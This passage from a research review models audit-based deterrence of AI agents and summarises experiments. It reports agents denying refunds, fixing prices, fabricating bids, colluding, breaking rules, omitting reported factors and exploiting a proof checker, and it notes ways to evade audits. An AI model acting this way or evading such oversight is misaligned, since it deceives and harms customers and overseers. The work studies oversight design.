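
where d(k) = 1 − (1 − q)^k is the chance that at least one of k independent witnesses spots a violation. Auditing more often than the condition requires only adds cost, so for each k the company should choose the lowest p that meets it.

Suppose the fixed cost is 2, each witness costs 1 and spots half of all violations, the gain is 10 and the penalty is 90. Then p × d must be at least 0.1:

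| Witnesses | Detection probability | Audit rate needed | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 13.3% | 0.533 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 11.4% | 0.571 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 10.7% | 0.64 |

Using two witnesses per audit achieves a given level of detection at the lowest cost. Adding a second witness raises the cost of each audit by a third and the chance of detection by half. Adding a third raises the cost by a quarter but the chance of detection by only a sixth.

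That comparison doesn't depend on the gain or the penalty, so the company can choose k from its costs and the accuracy of its witnesses, and then set p from the gain and the penalty. This doesn't work if the gain is so large that p would have to exceed 1. With a gain of 400, for example, p × d would have to be at least 0.82. Two witnesses would not be enough even if the company audited everything, so it would need three.

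The cheapest number of witnesses depends heavily on the fixed cost of an audit. If that cost were below 1, a single witness would be cheapest, because the company could start a new audit for little more than the price of another witness. If it were 10, three would be cheapest.

Suppose all the witnesses share a blind spot that covers 40% of violations. Detection falls by 40% whatever the number of witnesses, so two are still cheapest, but the audit rate has to rise to 22.2%, which raises the cost to 0.889 per action. The company would do better to buy witnesses without the blind spot, even at twice the price, because the cost would then be 0.80 per action. These figures assume that agents don't know where the blind spot is.

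### When the gain is uncertain

The company rarely knows how much an agent gains from a violation. If it plans for a gain of 10 but the true gain is 30, it sets the audit rate at 13.3% when it should be 33.3%, and each violation brings the agent 18 on average.

Planning for the average gain is a mistake, because it leaves every agent with an above-average gain undeterred. Suppose 80% of agents would gain 5 from a violation, 15% would gain 10 and 5% would gain 30, which makes the average 7. With two witnesses, the company's options are:

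| Gain the company plans for | Audit rate | Cost per action | Agents deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the average) | 9.6% | 0.38 | 80% |
| 10 (the 95th percentile) | 13.3% | 0.53 | 95% |
| 30 (the highest) | 33.3% | 1.33 | 100% |

The right percentile depends on how much harm a violation does. Moving from the average to the 95th percentile is worthwhile if an undetected violation costs the company more than about 1. Deterring the last 5% of agents costs another 0.80 per action, which is worthwhile only if an undetected violation costs more than about 18.

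If the agents are copies of one model and respond the same way, the 5% may instead be the chance that every agent gains 30. A company that could not survive that outcome should plan for the highest gain, even if the average damage doesn't justify it.

### The burden of false flags

So far the overhead has included only the audits themselves. Suppose the company audits 12.5% of a million actions, and its audits catch 80% of the violations among them but also wrongly flag 1% of the innocent actions. If agents deviate in 0.1% of all actions, there are 1,000 violations, of which the company audits 125 and catches 100. It also audits about 125,000 innocent actions and flags about 1,250 of them, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. If a person takes ten minutes to examine each flag, examining them all takes about 225 hours.

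A 1% error rate is realistic for automated checks. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, report on Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It blocked all 48 attacks its testers had prepared, but also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

The ratio of false flags to caught violations gets worse as deterrence improves. If deviation falls to 0.01% of actions, the same audits catch 10 violations and still flag 1,250 innocent actions. This imbalance adds to the temptation to cut audits that are working.

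False flags can also change the best number of witnesses. Suppose a flag from any one witness is enough, and each witness independently flags 1% of innocent actions. In the worked example, the number of false flags per million innocent actions rises from about 2,000 with one witness to about 2,650 with two and about 3,400 with three, even though the audit rate falls. If each false flag costs the company more than about 100, one witness becomes cheaper than two.

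The burden is heavier if the company penalises agents without checking the flags, because wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence. If a is the share of audits of honest work that end in a penalty, the audit rate has to satisfy

p ≥ g / (d × (g + F) − a × F)

When the error rate a is 1%, the required audit rate rises only from 12.5% to 12.6%, so wrongful penalties barely affect the choice between honesty and deviation. They can have a larger effect on whether honest operators stay. Suppose an operator makes a profit of 1 on each honest action. At a 1% error rate, it loses about 0.11 of that to wrongful penalties. At 10%, the company has to audit 14% of actions, and the operator loses about 1.27 per action, which is more than its profit, so it would do better to leave.

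*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of a firm that screens applicants, some of whom misrepresent themselves. The firm's decisions are most accurate at the lowest audit level that deters cheating. Beyond that level, more audits only flag honest applicants, and eventually the qualified ones stop applying. The safety margin for an uncertain gain therefore has a drawback that the earlier table left out.

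A heavier penalty with rarer audits doesn't remove this loss. With a penalty of 990, the company needs to audit only about 1.3% of actions and wrongly flags about 127 in a million. But each wrongful penalty is 11 times as large, so the average honest agent loses slightly more than before.

A better remedy is to check again before imposing a penalty. If an independent second check also wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions, the company penalizes only 12 or 13 innocent actions in the example and has to repeat about 1% of its audits. But if the second check also misses a fifth of real violations, overall detection falls from 80% to 64%, and the company has to raise the audit rate to 15.6%. A second check also helps little when both auditors misread the same ambiguous rule.

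Services that run language models for customers have adopted versions of this. *EigenAI* (2026) describes cheap random audits that carry no penalty, and a larger panel that meets only when someone formally disputes a result. The panel needs a majority of about two-thirds to take a provider's deposit. In an example from *VeriLLM* (2025), a provider whose work fails a check loses 2 if it accepts the verdict. If it asks a larger panel to review the work instead, it ends up 6 ahead if it wins and 10 behind if it loses. Disputing is worthwhile only if the provider has a better than even chance of winning. As long as the larger panel is usually right, honest providers therefore have reason to dispute and cheats don't.

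### Tuning the audit rate and the deposit

A designer can raise the penalty by requiring a larger deposit instead of adding witnesses. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, study this choice in a simulated market for AI-generated images, where computing providers may skip work that customers have paid for. Honest work costs a provider about 60% of its payment, and cheating saves about 80% of that cost, so the gain is about 48% of the payment. Audits always expose cheating, and a provider that is caught loses the payment and its deposit. At an audit rate of 10%, the deposit has to exceed about 3.8 times the payment to deter cheating (0.48 / 0.1 − 1).

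Shi and colleagues drew 50,000 combinations of costs and savings to allow for uncertainty. The deposit needed at a 10% audit rate averaged 3.8 payments, but the 95th percentile was 5.1 and the 99th was 5.5. A deposit set at the average would fail to deter cheating in about half of the draws.

They then tested 2,400 combinations of 60 audit rates, from 3% to 30%, and 40 deposits of up to 15 payments. They recommend a 10% audit rate with a deposit of 7 payments. This makes honesty the better choice in more than 99.9% of draws in one of their calculations and about 96% in another. The second calculation lowers the effective audit rate by about 18% for a typical provider, which probably explains the difference.

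Shi and colleagues call audit rates below 5% ungovernable because no deposit they tested reached 99% safety there. That result depends on the largest deposit in their grid. By their own formula, a deposit of roughly 20 payments would be enough at an audit rate of 4%. The real limit is how much capital honest providers can afford to lock up, a cost that their comparison leaves out.

They also simulated 100 providers that learned from experience over 500 rounds whether to work honestly or cheat:

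| Mechanism | Share of honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits or deposits | 1.2% |
| 10% audits with deposits | 89.1% |
| 10% audits with deposits and reputation | 95.7% |
| Full auditing with deposits | 98.8% |

Reputation works by reducing the future income of providers that fail audits. It helped about as much as raising the audit rate from 10% to 14%. Full auditing raised honesty by another 3.1 percentage points, at ten times the auditing cost.

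Full auditing probably stopped all deliberate cheating in this simulation. The learners still made about 2.4% of their choices at random in the last round, and if half of those were cheating, honesty could not exceed 98.8%. Random choices also explain the 1.2% honesty without audits. With 10% audits, some learners kept cheating on purpose, perhaps because they judged cheating by recent results. At that rate, a provider that cheats ten times in a row has a 35% chance of never being audited. An agent that reads and believes the published audit rate wouldn't need to learn from recent results, so the simulation is better evidence about agents in training than about language models that can reason about the rules.

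### Audits that respond to suspicion

Deposits can become less effective as a deterrent over time. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study providers that run language models for customers and may secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Restaking* means using a deposit that already secures the Ethereum blockchain to secure another service as well. A provider caught by an audit typically loses a fraction of its remaining deposit.

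Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation, pd is 0.1, and a penalty takes half of a deposit of 180. The first penalty is 90, which is just enough to deter the agent. That leaves a deposit of 90, so the next penalty is only 45, and another violation earns the agent 4.5 on average. Shang and colleagues calculate that three existing services have this weakness. Using the services' published settings, they estimate that a provider that always cheated could earn between 1.5% and 8% more than an honest one, though they did not observe any provider doing so.

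Taking the whole deposit at the first offence would solve this. In simulations, it made every cheating strategy lose heavily. But a language model can give different outputs even when it is rerun honestly, so a single false alarm could cost an honest provider its whole deposit.

Their alternative raises the audit rate for providers that look suspicious:

audit rate = baseline rate + sensitivity × suspicion score

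The score is a running average of warning signs, such as unusual outputs, changes in response time and disagreement with other providers. Providers with bad records also lose a larger share of their deposits when caught. A deposit stays at risk for a period after a provider asks to withdraw it.

Shang and colleagues then look for the lowest baseline audit rate that still deters cheating. If the audit rate does not depend on suspicion, the baseline has to be 37%. With a sensitivity of 0.5 it falls to 14.5%, and with a sensitivity of 1 it is close to zero. They assume that constant cheating produces a suspicion score of 0.45, so a provider that always cheats faces an audit rate of 37% in both of the first two cases (0.145 + 0.5 × 0.45 in the second). Honest providers are audited less often when the rate depends on suspicion, because the model gives them a suspicion score of zero. If ordinary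 work produced a score of 0.1, they would face a rate of 19.5% instead of 14.5% at a sensitivity of 0.5.

These rates are unsafe to copy. In the example, the deposit is 0.3 of a provider's pay for one round, and cheating saves 0.25 of that pay every round. After two rounds of cheating, a provider has gained more than the deposit, so losing the deposit alone can't deter it. It would also have to lose future business, which the formula doesn't count. Shang and colleagues report that the trade-off disappears with a deposit of about 120 rounds' pay, which is closer to what existing services would need.

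They also simulated six ways of cheating. The table gives the extra income from each, compared with honest work. The fixed scheme audits 20% of the time and takes half of the remaining deposit. The adaptive scheme has the same baseline rate but takes only a tenth of the deposit from a provider with a clean record.

| Strategy | Fixed scheme | Adaptive scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random half the time | +4.2% | +5.1% |
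| Cheat periodically | +10.3% | +6.7% |
| Cheat at the most profitable constant rate | +9.4% | +6.2% |
| Learn by trial and error when to cheat | +6.4% | +4.6% |
| Cheat, then leave | +11.8% | +9.3% |
| Keep cheating while withdrawing | +10.3% | +6.7% |

Every strategy is still profitable under both schemes. Shang and colleagues had weakened the adaptive scheme's first penalty to isolate the effect of its other parts. When they raised it to 30% of the deposit, cheating at a constant rate was never profitable, and cheating before leaving lost 8.8%. At 50%, the same share as in the fixed scheme, cheating before leaving lost 31%. This like-for-like comparison is better evidence for the adaptive scheme than the table is.

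A fixed scheme could often match the adaptive one by auditing more. At the settings of existing services, it would have to audit at 1.1 times the adaptive scheme's baseline rate for providers that expect to stay a short time, and at 2.5 times that rate for those that expect to stay much longer. The adaptive scheme may not be worth building for the short-stay providers.

The scheme depends on cheating leaving a visible signal, which Shang and colleagues measured on nine pairs of Qwen2.5 language models. In all nine pairs, constant cheating produced a stronger signal than they had assumed. But when the substitute was just a compressed version of the promised model, their fitted curves showed a weaker signal than assumed whenever a provider cheats less than about half the time, so occasional cheating would be harder to notice than in their simulations.

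Their estimate of providers' patience also looks too low. They weight each day's income at 92% to 98% of the previous day's, mainly to allow for providers leaving. The departure rates they measured, 0.5% to 1.5% a day, imply weights of about 98.5% to 99.5%. More patient providers gain more from wearing down a deposit, so the low estimate understates how weak fixed schemes are.

### What logging and checking cost

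Keeping records takes little time compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds to add an entry to a tamper-evident log. Writing to a database took longer in *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), with a median of 6.34 milliseconds over 20 measurements, but all the checks and records together took well under 0.2% of the total running time. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks each tool call and signs a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

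Thorough audits cost far more. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to examine code that had already passed the tests in five programming benchmarks. For each submission, an agent read the task, wrote new tests for requirements the code might violate, and confirmed that a known correct solution passed them. A second agent then judged whether each failed test checked something the task required. On three of the benchmarks, this cost about $9 per submission, based on the paper's estimate of the total cost.

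It also found that 34.4% of the 4,487 submissions that had passed violated a requirement of the task. Many of these violations were probably errors rather than strategic deviations, but the cost of finding them gives a rough idea of what a careful review costs.

An auditor can save money by checking only part of each piece of work. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a way to prove that a provider ran the promised language model. The provider first commits to the intermediate results of every step, and only then learns which steps it must prove. For a small model with 47 steps, proving seven of them took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47.

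Whether partial audits are good value depends on how many steps the provider falsifies. Two of the seven steps the audit checks are always the same, and the other five are sampled from the remaining 45. If only one of those 45 is false, the audit catches it 11% of the time, and the company would detect twice as much cheating for the same money by checking fewer answers completely. If eight are false, the audit catches at least one 64% of the time, and checking many answers partially is much better value. A provider that knows the rule therefore has a reason to concentrate its cheating in as few steps as possible.

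In a test on a model with 70 billion parameters, Lim and Yong sampled three of 161 steps, which gives a 1.9% chance of catching a single false step. The deterrence condition then requires a penalty of about 53 times the gain if the company audits every answer, and about 536 times if it audits one in ten.

### Directing audits where they matter

Das and colleagues set a separate audit rate for each kind of claim, and a company can do the same for actions that offer different gains. Suppose a tenth of actions offer a gain of 30 and the rest offer 5. With two witnesses and the earlier costs, deterring all violations costs 1.33 per action at a single audit rate, but 0.39 if the company audits the high-gain actions at 33.3% and the others at 7%.

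Audit rates should depend on how much an agent could gain from a violation, not on how often violations happened in the past. An action may have a clean record only because the company audits it heavily. The scheme also fails if agents can disguise valuable actions as ordinary ones. For example, an agent that disguised a violation worth 30 as an action audited 7% of the time would earn about 24 on average.

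The risk is greatest when audits depend on what the agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies audits of agents' lists of the factors that influenced their answers. When factors with a larger reported influence were more likely to be audited, a simulated agent that maximised its score left out 36.9% of them. Making 10% of the audits independent of the report restored truthful reporting for about 98%. Real language models adapted much less to the audit rule unless they saw tables of the rewards, so the 36.9% indicates a risk from capable strategic agents and is not an estimate of how current models behave.

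*TensorCommitments* (2026) uses a similar safeguard when choosing which layers of a model to check. It sometimes chooses by a score that ranks the layers and sometimes at random, and it draws only after the provider has committed to its results. Without the random part, a provider could cheat safely in any layer that the score left out. For the same reason, a company should keep the audit rate for its lowest-risk actions high enough to deter cheating for the gain available there.

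An auditor can also use checks that take little compute to decide which actions need more intensive ones. *AgentTrust* (2026) applies fixed rules to each tool call and sends only ambiguous cases to a language model. It reached the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios written by its developers. *ElephantBroker* (2026) stores its verdicts, so it can answer in under 5 milliseconds when an agent repeats a call it has already checked. But a stored verdict may be wrong if the same action breaks a rule in a new context. Simple rules also miss a lot by themselves. A filter in *Governed MCP* caught only about 13 of 50 hostile prompts in a related test.

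Auditors can also save work by reusing tests across submissions, because rerunning a test takes much less effort than writing a good one. In a reduced version of their method, Yao and colleagues examined a few randomly chosen submissions for each task, then ran any new tests on all the other submissions for that task. This version found 72.4% of the faulty submissions that the full audit had found, at 15.4% of the cost.

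However, it also rejected 947 of the about 1,670 submissions that the full audit had cleared. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, because a test based on one reading of the task fails every submission that relied on another. If the full audit was right, sharing findings this way wrongly flagged more than half of the sound work. A company could still use shared tests to decide which work to examine next, but it should review each case separately before penalising anyone.

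### Which inputs to measure first

Some mistakes in the inputs only waste money, while others remove deterrence. In the design with two witnesses and an audit rate of 13.3%, if witnesses cost twice as much as expected, the company pays 0.80 per action instead of 0.533, but agents still have no reason to deviate. A violation brings the agent 3.2 on average if each witness spots 30% of violations instead of 50%, and 18 if the gain is 30 instead of 10.

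Several teams have timed their logs and checks on working systems. These are the best published measurements of any input, but timing matters least here. Evidence on detection and false flags is thinner and comes mostly from cases that the developers chose. For the gain from a violation, Shi and colleagues assumed a range of values, and Shang and colleagues used price differences between models. Neither team observed an agent deciding whether a violation was worthwhile.

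A company that plants violations to keep its witnesses diligent can also use them to measure q. If a witness spots 100 of 200 planted violations, q is probably between 43% and 57%. To guard against overestimating q, the company can use the lower figure, which raises the audit rate only from 13.3% to 14.8%. Planted violations don't measure the gain, so the company has to estimate it by watching how agents respond when the audit rate or the penalty changes.

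## Experiments with language-model agents

Experimenters can test the deterrence condition by changing the audit rate, the quality of the audits or the penalty, and counting how often language-model agents break a rule. Few have done so directly, and most have instead changed related factors, such as how the rule describes its penalty or whether agents see a teammate cheat and go unpunished.

### Deviation that nobody asked for

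A test of deterrence needs agents that sometimes deviate without encouragement. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School looked for such behaviour with Andon Labs, which tests AI models in simulated businesses. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit but neither told them to cut corners nor forbade it.

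The agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email each other, and some of them fixed prices. One three-agent cartel broke up when a member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed price.

The deterrence condition predicts this when a violation earns money and there is no threat of an audit. But the study doesn't test the condition, because it didn't compare agents under different audits or penalties.

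The agents paid $2 a day plus a fee for the text they processed, so thinking longer cost them more. Their logs show that they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most requests, often without reading them. There was no comparison group that could think for free, so it is hard to know whether the fee caused the change. If it did, a company that charges its witnesses for computing should expect them to skip checks too.

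Newer models still behave this way. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in Andon Labs' simulation while fabricating supplier bids.

Some of what looks like deviation is error. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studies agents that agree to contracts and then decide whether to keep them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as suppliers, made more profit than a cooperative benchmark agent, but they broke contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. Agents kept breaking contracts even when the terms became much easier to meet, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, assisted by a language model, classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'.

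### Changing the audit rate

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, experiment with two agents built on GPT-4.1. A trader proposes a trade, and a risk manager approves or rejects it without knowing the trader's true intentions. In the main condition, the trader attaches claims that the manager can check, such as that the risk is within the limit. The researchers set the audit rate at six levels from 0% to 100% and ran five batches of 200 proposals at each level.

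Fewer than 1% of approved proposals broke the limits at any audit rate, including zero, so the audits had almost nothing to deter. In borderline cases, audits reduced the two agents' combined payoff from 1.64 per proposal with no audits to 1.54 with full audits, mainly because audits cost money and failed audits brought penalties. The attached claims made a much larger difference. The manager approved over 96% of borderline but acceptable proposals when they came with claims, and at most about 9% when they did not.

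The researchers then fixed the audit rate at 30% and varied the gain from an approved violation and the penalty for a detected one. The third column of the table applies the deterrence condition, g / (g + F), and ignores the small cost of writing the claims:

| Gain | Penalty | Detection needed to deter | Audits that failed | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
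| 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

By auditing 30% of proposals, the manager can detect at most 30% of violations, which is enough to deter a calculating trader only in the last row. In the first two rows, such a trader would misreport whenever a lie could get a bad trade approved, yet bad approvals stayed rare. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that audits restrained the trader even under strong temptation. But bad approvals were also rare without audits, so GPT-4.1 may have been reluctant to misreport anyway, or the manager's other rules may have blocked most bad trades.

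The failed audits don't settle the question. An audit fails whenever a claim breaks a limit or contradicts another claim, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that an agent lied. The failure rate fell from 20% to 17% under the heaviest penalty, which is the right direction, but each figure comes from only about 300 audits. Another set of runs, also with a 30% audit rate and full checks, had a failure rate of 26%, so similar runs differed by more than the apparent effect of the penalty.

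Bańka and Chudziak also report that checking one randomly chosen claim kept bad approvals as low as checking all four, which they credit to the threat of a spot check. But if 26% of full audits fail because of at least one bad claim, a random claim should fail at least 6.5% of the time, or in about 20 of 300 audits, and none did. The faults may have been contradictions between claims, which a check of one claim cannot reveal. If so, something other than the spot checks kept bad approvals low.

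### When a stated penalty backfires

A rule can work better with no stated penalty than with a weak penalty. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The assistant had to choose a toner cartridge supplier, and a regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

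The researchers described enforcement in four ways. One version mentioned no penalty. The others paired a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit, and a $7,200 fine with a "likely" one. A buyer that cares only about money would comply only if it thought the chance of detection was 100%, at least 50%, and at least 33%, respectively.

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and did not mention a penalty, compliance averaged about 98% across the models. Adding the small fine and the unlikely audit cut the average to about 84%. Five models still complied every time, but others changed sharply:

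| Model | Compliance with no stated penalty | Compliance with a small fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began fining them for it. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. On this account, the agents first treated the regulation as binding and began to weigh costs only when the prompt stated one. The deterrence condition does not allow for this change, because it assumes that agents always weigh gains against penalties.

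The result can also be consistent with the condition. An agent that knows only that the law requires certified suppliers may assume that the penalty is heavy. When it learns that the fine is $2,400 and an audit is unlikely, its expected penalty falls, and it has less reason to comply. Either way, a company that relies on a weak penalty may do better not to disclose how weak it is.

Some models also broke the rule when breaking it was a bad deal. In one version, the prompt stated that certified suppliers were not mandatory but warned of a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. If "likely" means more than half the time, the expected fine was over $3,600, well above the $2,400 saving. Four models complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 27%. These two may have treated the explicit permission as decisive, or may not have compared the expected fine with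 the saving.

The experiment can't show whether agents respond more to the audit or to the fine, because the two rise together. That matters for setting p and F because, in studies of people, the certainty of being caught has more effect than the severity of the punishment, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* notes. The set-up also favoured violations. The prompt told the assistant to watch costs and delivery times, the uncertified suppliers were better on price, quality and speed, and the fine would fall on the company, not on the agent.

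Models differed so much that the choice of model could matter more than the choice of penalty. Across the same set of regulatory conditions, overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. Neither standard benchmarks nor developers' accounts of how they trained a model predicted how often it would comply. Most violations would be easy for an auditor to find, since 96% of the more than 6,000 violations came with reasoning that mentioned the rule.

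Models follow payoffs more closely when experimenters spell them out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, five commercial models that could see the payoffs switched between honest and misleading reports almost every time the audit rule changed. This is mainly evidence that the models can work out which option has the higher payoff, and weaker evidence of what they would do in an ordinary job.

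### A ban with and without enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written ban on collusion with a system that enforces one. In its simulated market, two firms run by language models each decide how much of two products to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can't send each other messages, but they can divide the market by each specialising in a different product, which gives each firm more control over that product's price. The researchers tested three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

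Each pair played under three conditions, with 90 runs per condition across all pairs. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a public file, the *governance manifest*, set out the possible violations, the sanctions and the ways back to good standing. A simple program with fixed thresholds checked each round's results for signs of collusion and imposed the sanctions.

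The sanctions began with a warning. Repeat offenders lost 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200. The program could also suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms that improved their behaviour earned credits that reduced later fines.

The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised, compared with what two competing firms would do:

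| Level of collusion | No rules | Written ban | Enforced manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate (2) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong (3) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (average grade 3.60 versus 2.93). The manifest reduced collusion in all six pairs. If the manifest had no effect, all six pairs would change in the same direction about 3% of the time.

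This is good evidence that the enforcement system as a whole changed behaviour, but it is harder to say which part did so. Every round, agents under the manifest received a notice that listed what the program monitored, their current status and how to recover from a penalty. No group received the notices without the fines, so the advice in the notices may have caused some of the change.

Agents also kept colluding after they knew the penalties, so the threat alone was not enough to stop them. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines over the 90 runs, and 81 runs included at least one sanction. Some agents may have changed their behavior only after paying a fine, or may have found some collusion worth the fine.

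The program also checked for the same signs of collusion that the researchers used to grade the runs, so an agent could learn to stay below the thresholds and still limit competition in some other way. Total profit was about 16% lower than in the unregulated market, which suggests a real change, but the fines may account for part of the difference.

Market results alone cannot show whether a cartel is held together by threats or arose by accident, according to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). The paper proposes forcing one agent to break the cartel's pattern in a copy of the market and checking whether its rival retaliates. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure only the pattern, so their result doesn't show whether the manifest ended an understanding between the firms or just made specialisation less profitable.

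They state a deterrence condition much like the one above, but their main results cover only one combination of monitoring and sanctions, in which every round was monitored. Less frequent monitoring might have been enough, or it might have allowed severe collusion to return.

### Seeing others get away with it

Agents can form beliefs about the audit rate by watching each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In most of the experiments, each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

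Agents in teams could read a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. The label therefore rewarded cheating and never correct code. An agent had something to gain by cheating and no credit to lose, so the term F in the deterrence condition was zero.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Without seeing an example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In teams with an empty record whose agents were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

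To see whether an audit would change this, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheating agent had been penalised. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%, with 168 agents in each group. Deterrence theory predicts such a fall, but most agents still cheated. The effects of the audit and the penalty can't be separated because the added line reported both. The line also didn't tell the other agents how likely they were to be audited.

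Agents copied cheats even when a reviewer reliably rejected them. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all of them labelled as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. An agent that expected the same reviewer to judge its work had almost nothing to gain by cheating. Vaid suggests that a record can show agents how to cheat, as well as imply that cheating is allowed, because it contains working code that passes the faulty test. A company might therefore do better to keep exposed violations out of shared records, although Vaid hasn't tested this. Feedback on a caught attempt can also make later attempts harder to detect.

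Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team chat, 12 of 80 did, and after two warnings, 2 of 80 did. But when the cheater's submission was already labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An agent that sees the system accept cheating has evidence that no punishment backs the warning.

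Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one programming problem, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds, or 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A company that tested only that problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread.

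The effect on later work also depended on whether the same agent continued. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Restarting agents between tasks may therefore limit this effect.

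These experiments provide stronger causal evidence than most, because Vaid fixed the designs in advance and often changed only one line between groups. They used many agents but covered a narrow range of models and tasks. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for related models in other settings, because Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites.

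### Twenty-four whistleblowers without power

In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in which agents began to act as witnesses without being asked. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, and Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describe the experiment in detail. The researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to unproved conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

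The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages, report problems through a feedback channel and read a shared library of all accepted proofs. Their instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the system would detect any attempt to get around the checks and give it no credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a weakness in the automatic checker that made it accept a trivial proof in place of a real one. The library stored the agent's proof, so other agents could study the method, and some also shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

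Nine agents used the exploit without apparent reluctance, and five more held back at first but then joined in. Another 24 refused and raised the alarm. The other 62 never found out, because the cheating agents finished the problems so quickly.

The behavior of the agents that changed their minds largely fits the deterrence condition. They had been told that cheating would certainly be detected, but the library contained cheats that had passed, and some agents concluded that the warning was a bluff. Honest work was also becoming less rewarding. The first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the credit to a cheat. The expected penalty therefore fell, and the gain from cheating rose relative to honest work.

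The 24 whistleblowers are harder to explain in this way. Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, only 14 used it, although it brought credit and nobody enforced the rule. If the 38 had cared only about credit, they would all have cheated. They may differ from the other 62 agents, since an agent that inspects other agents' proofs may also be more careful about its own.

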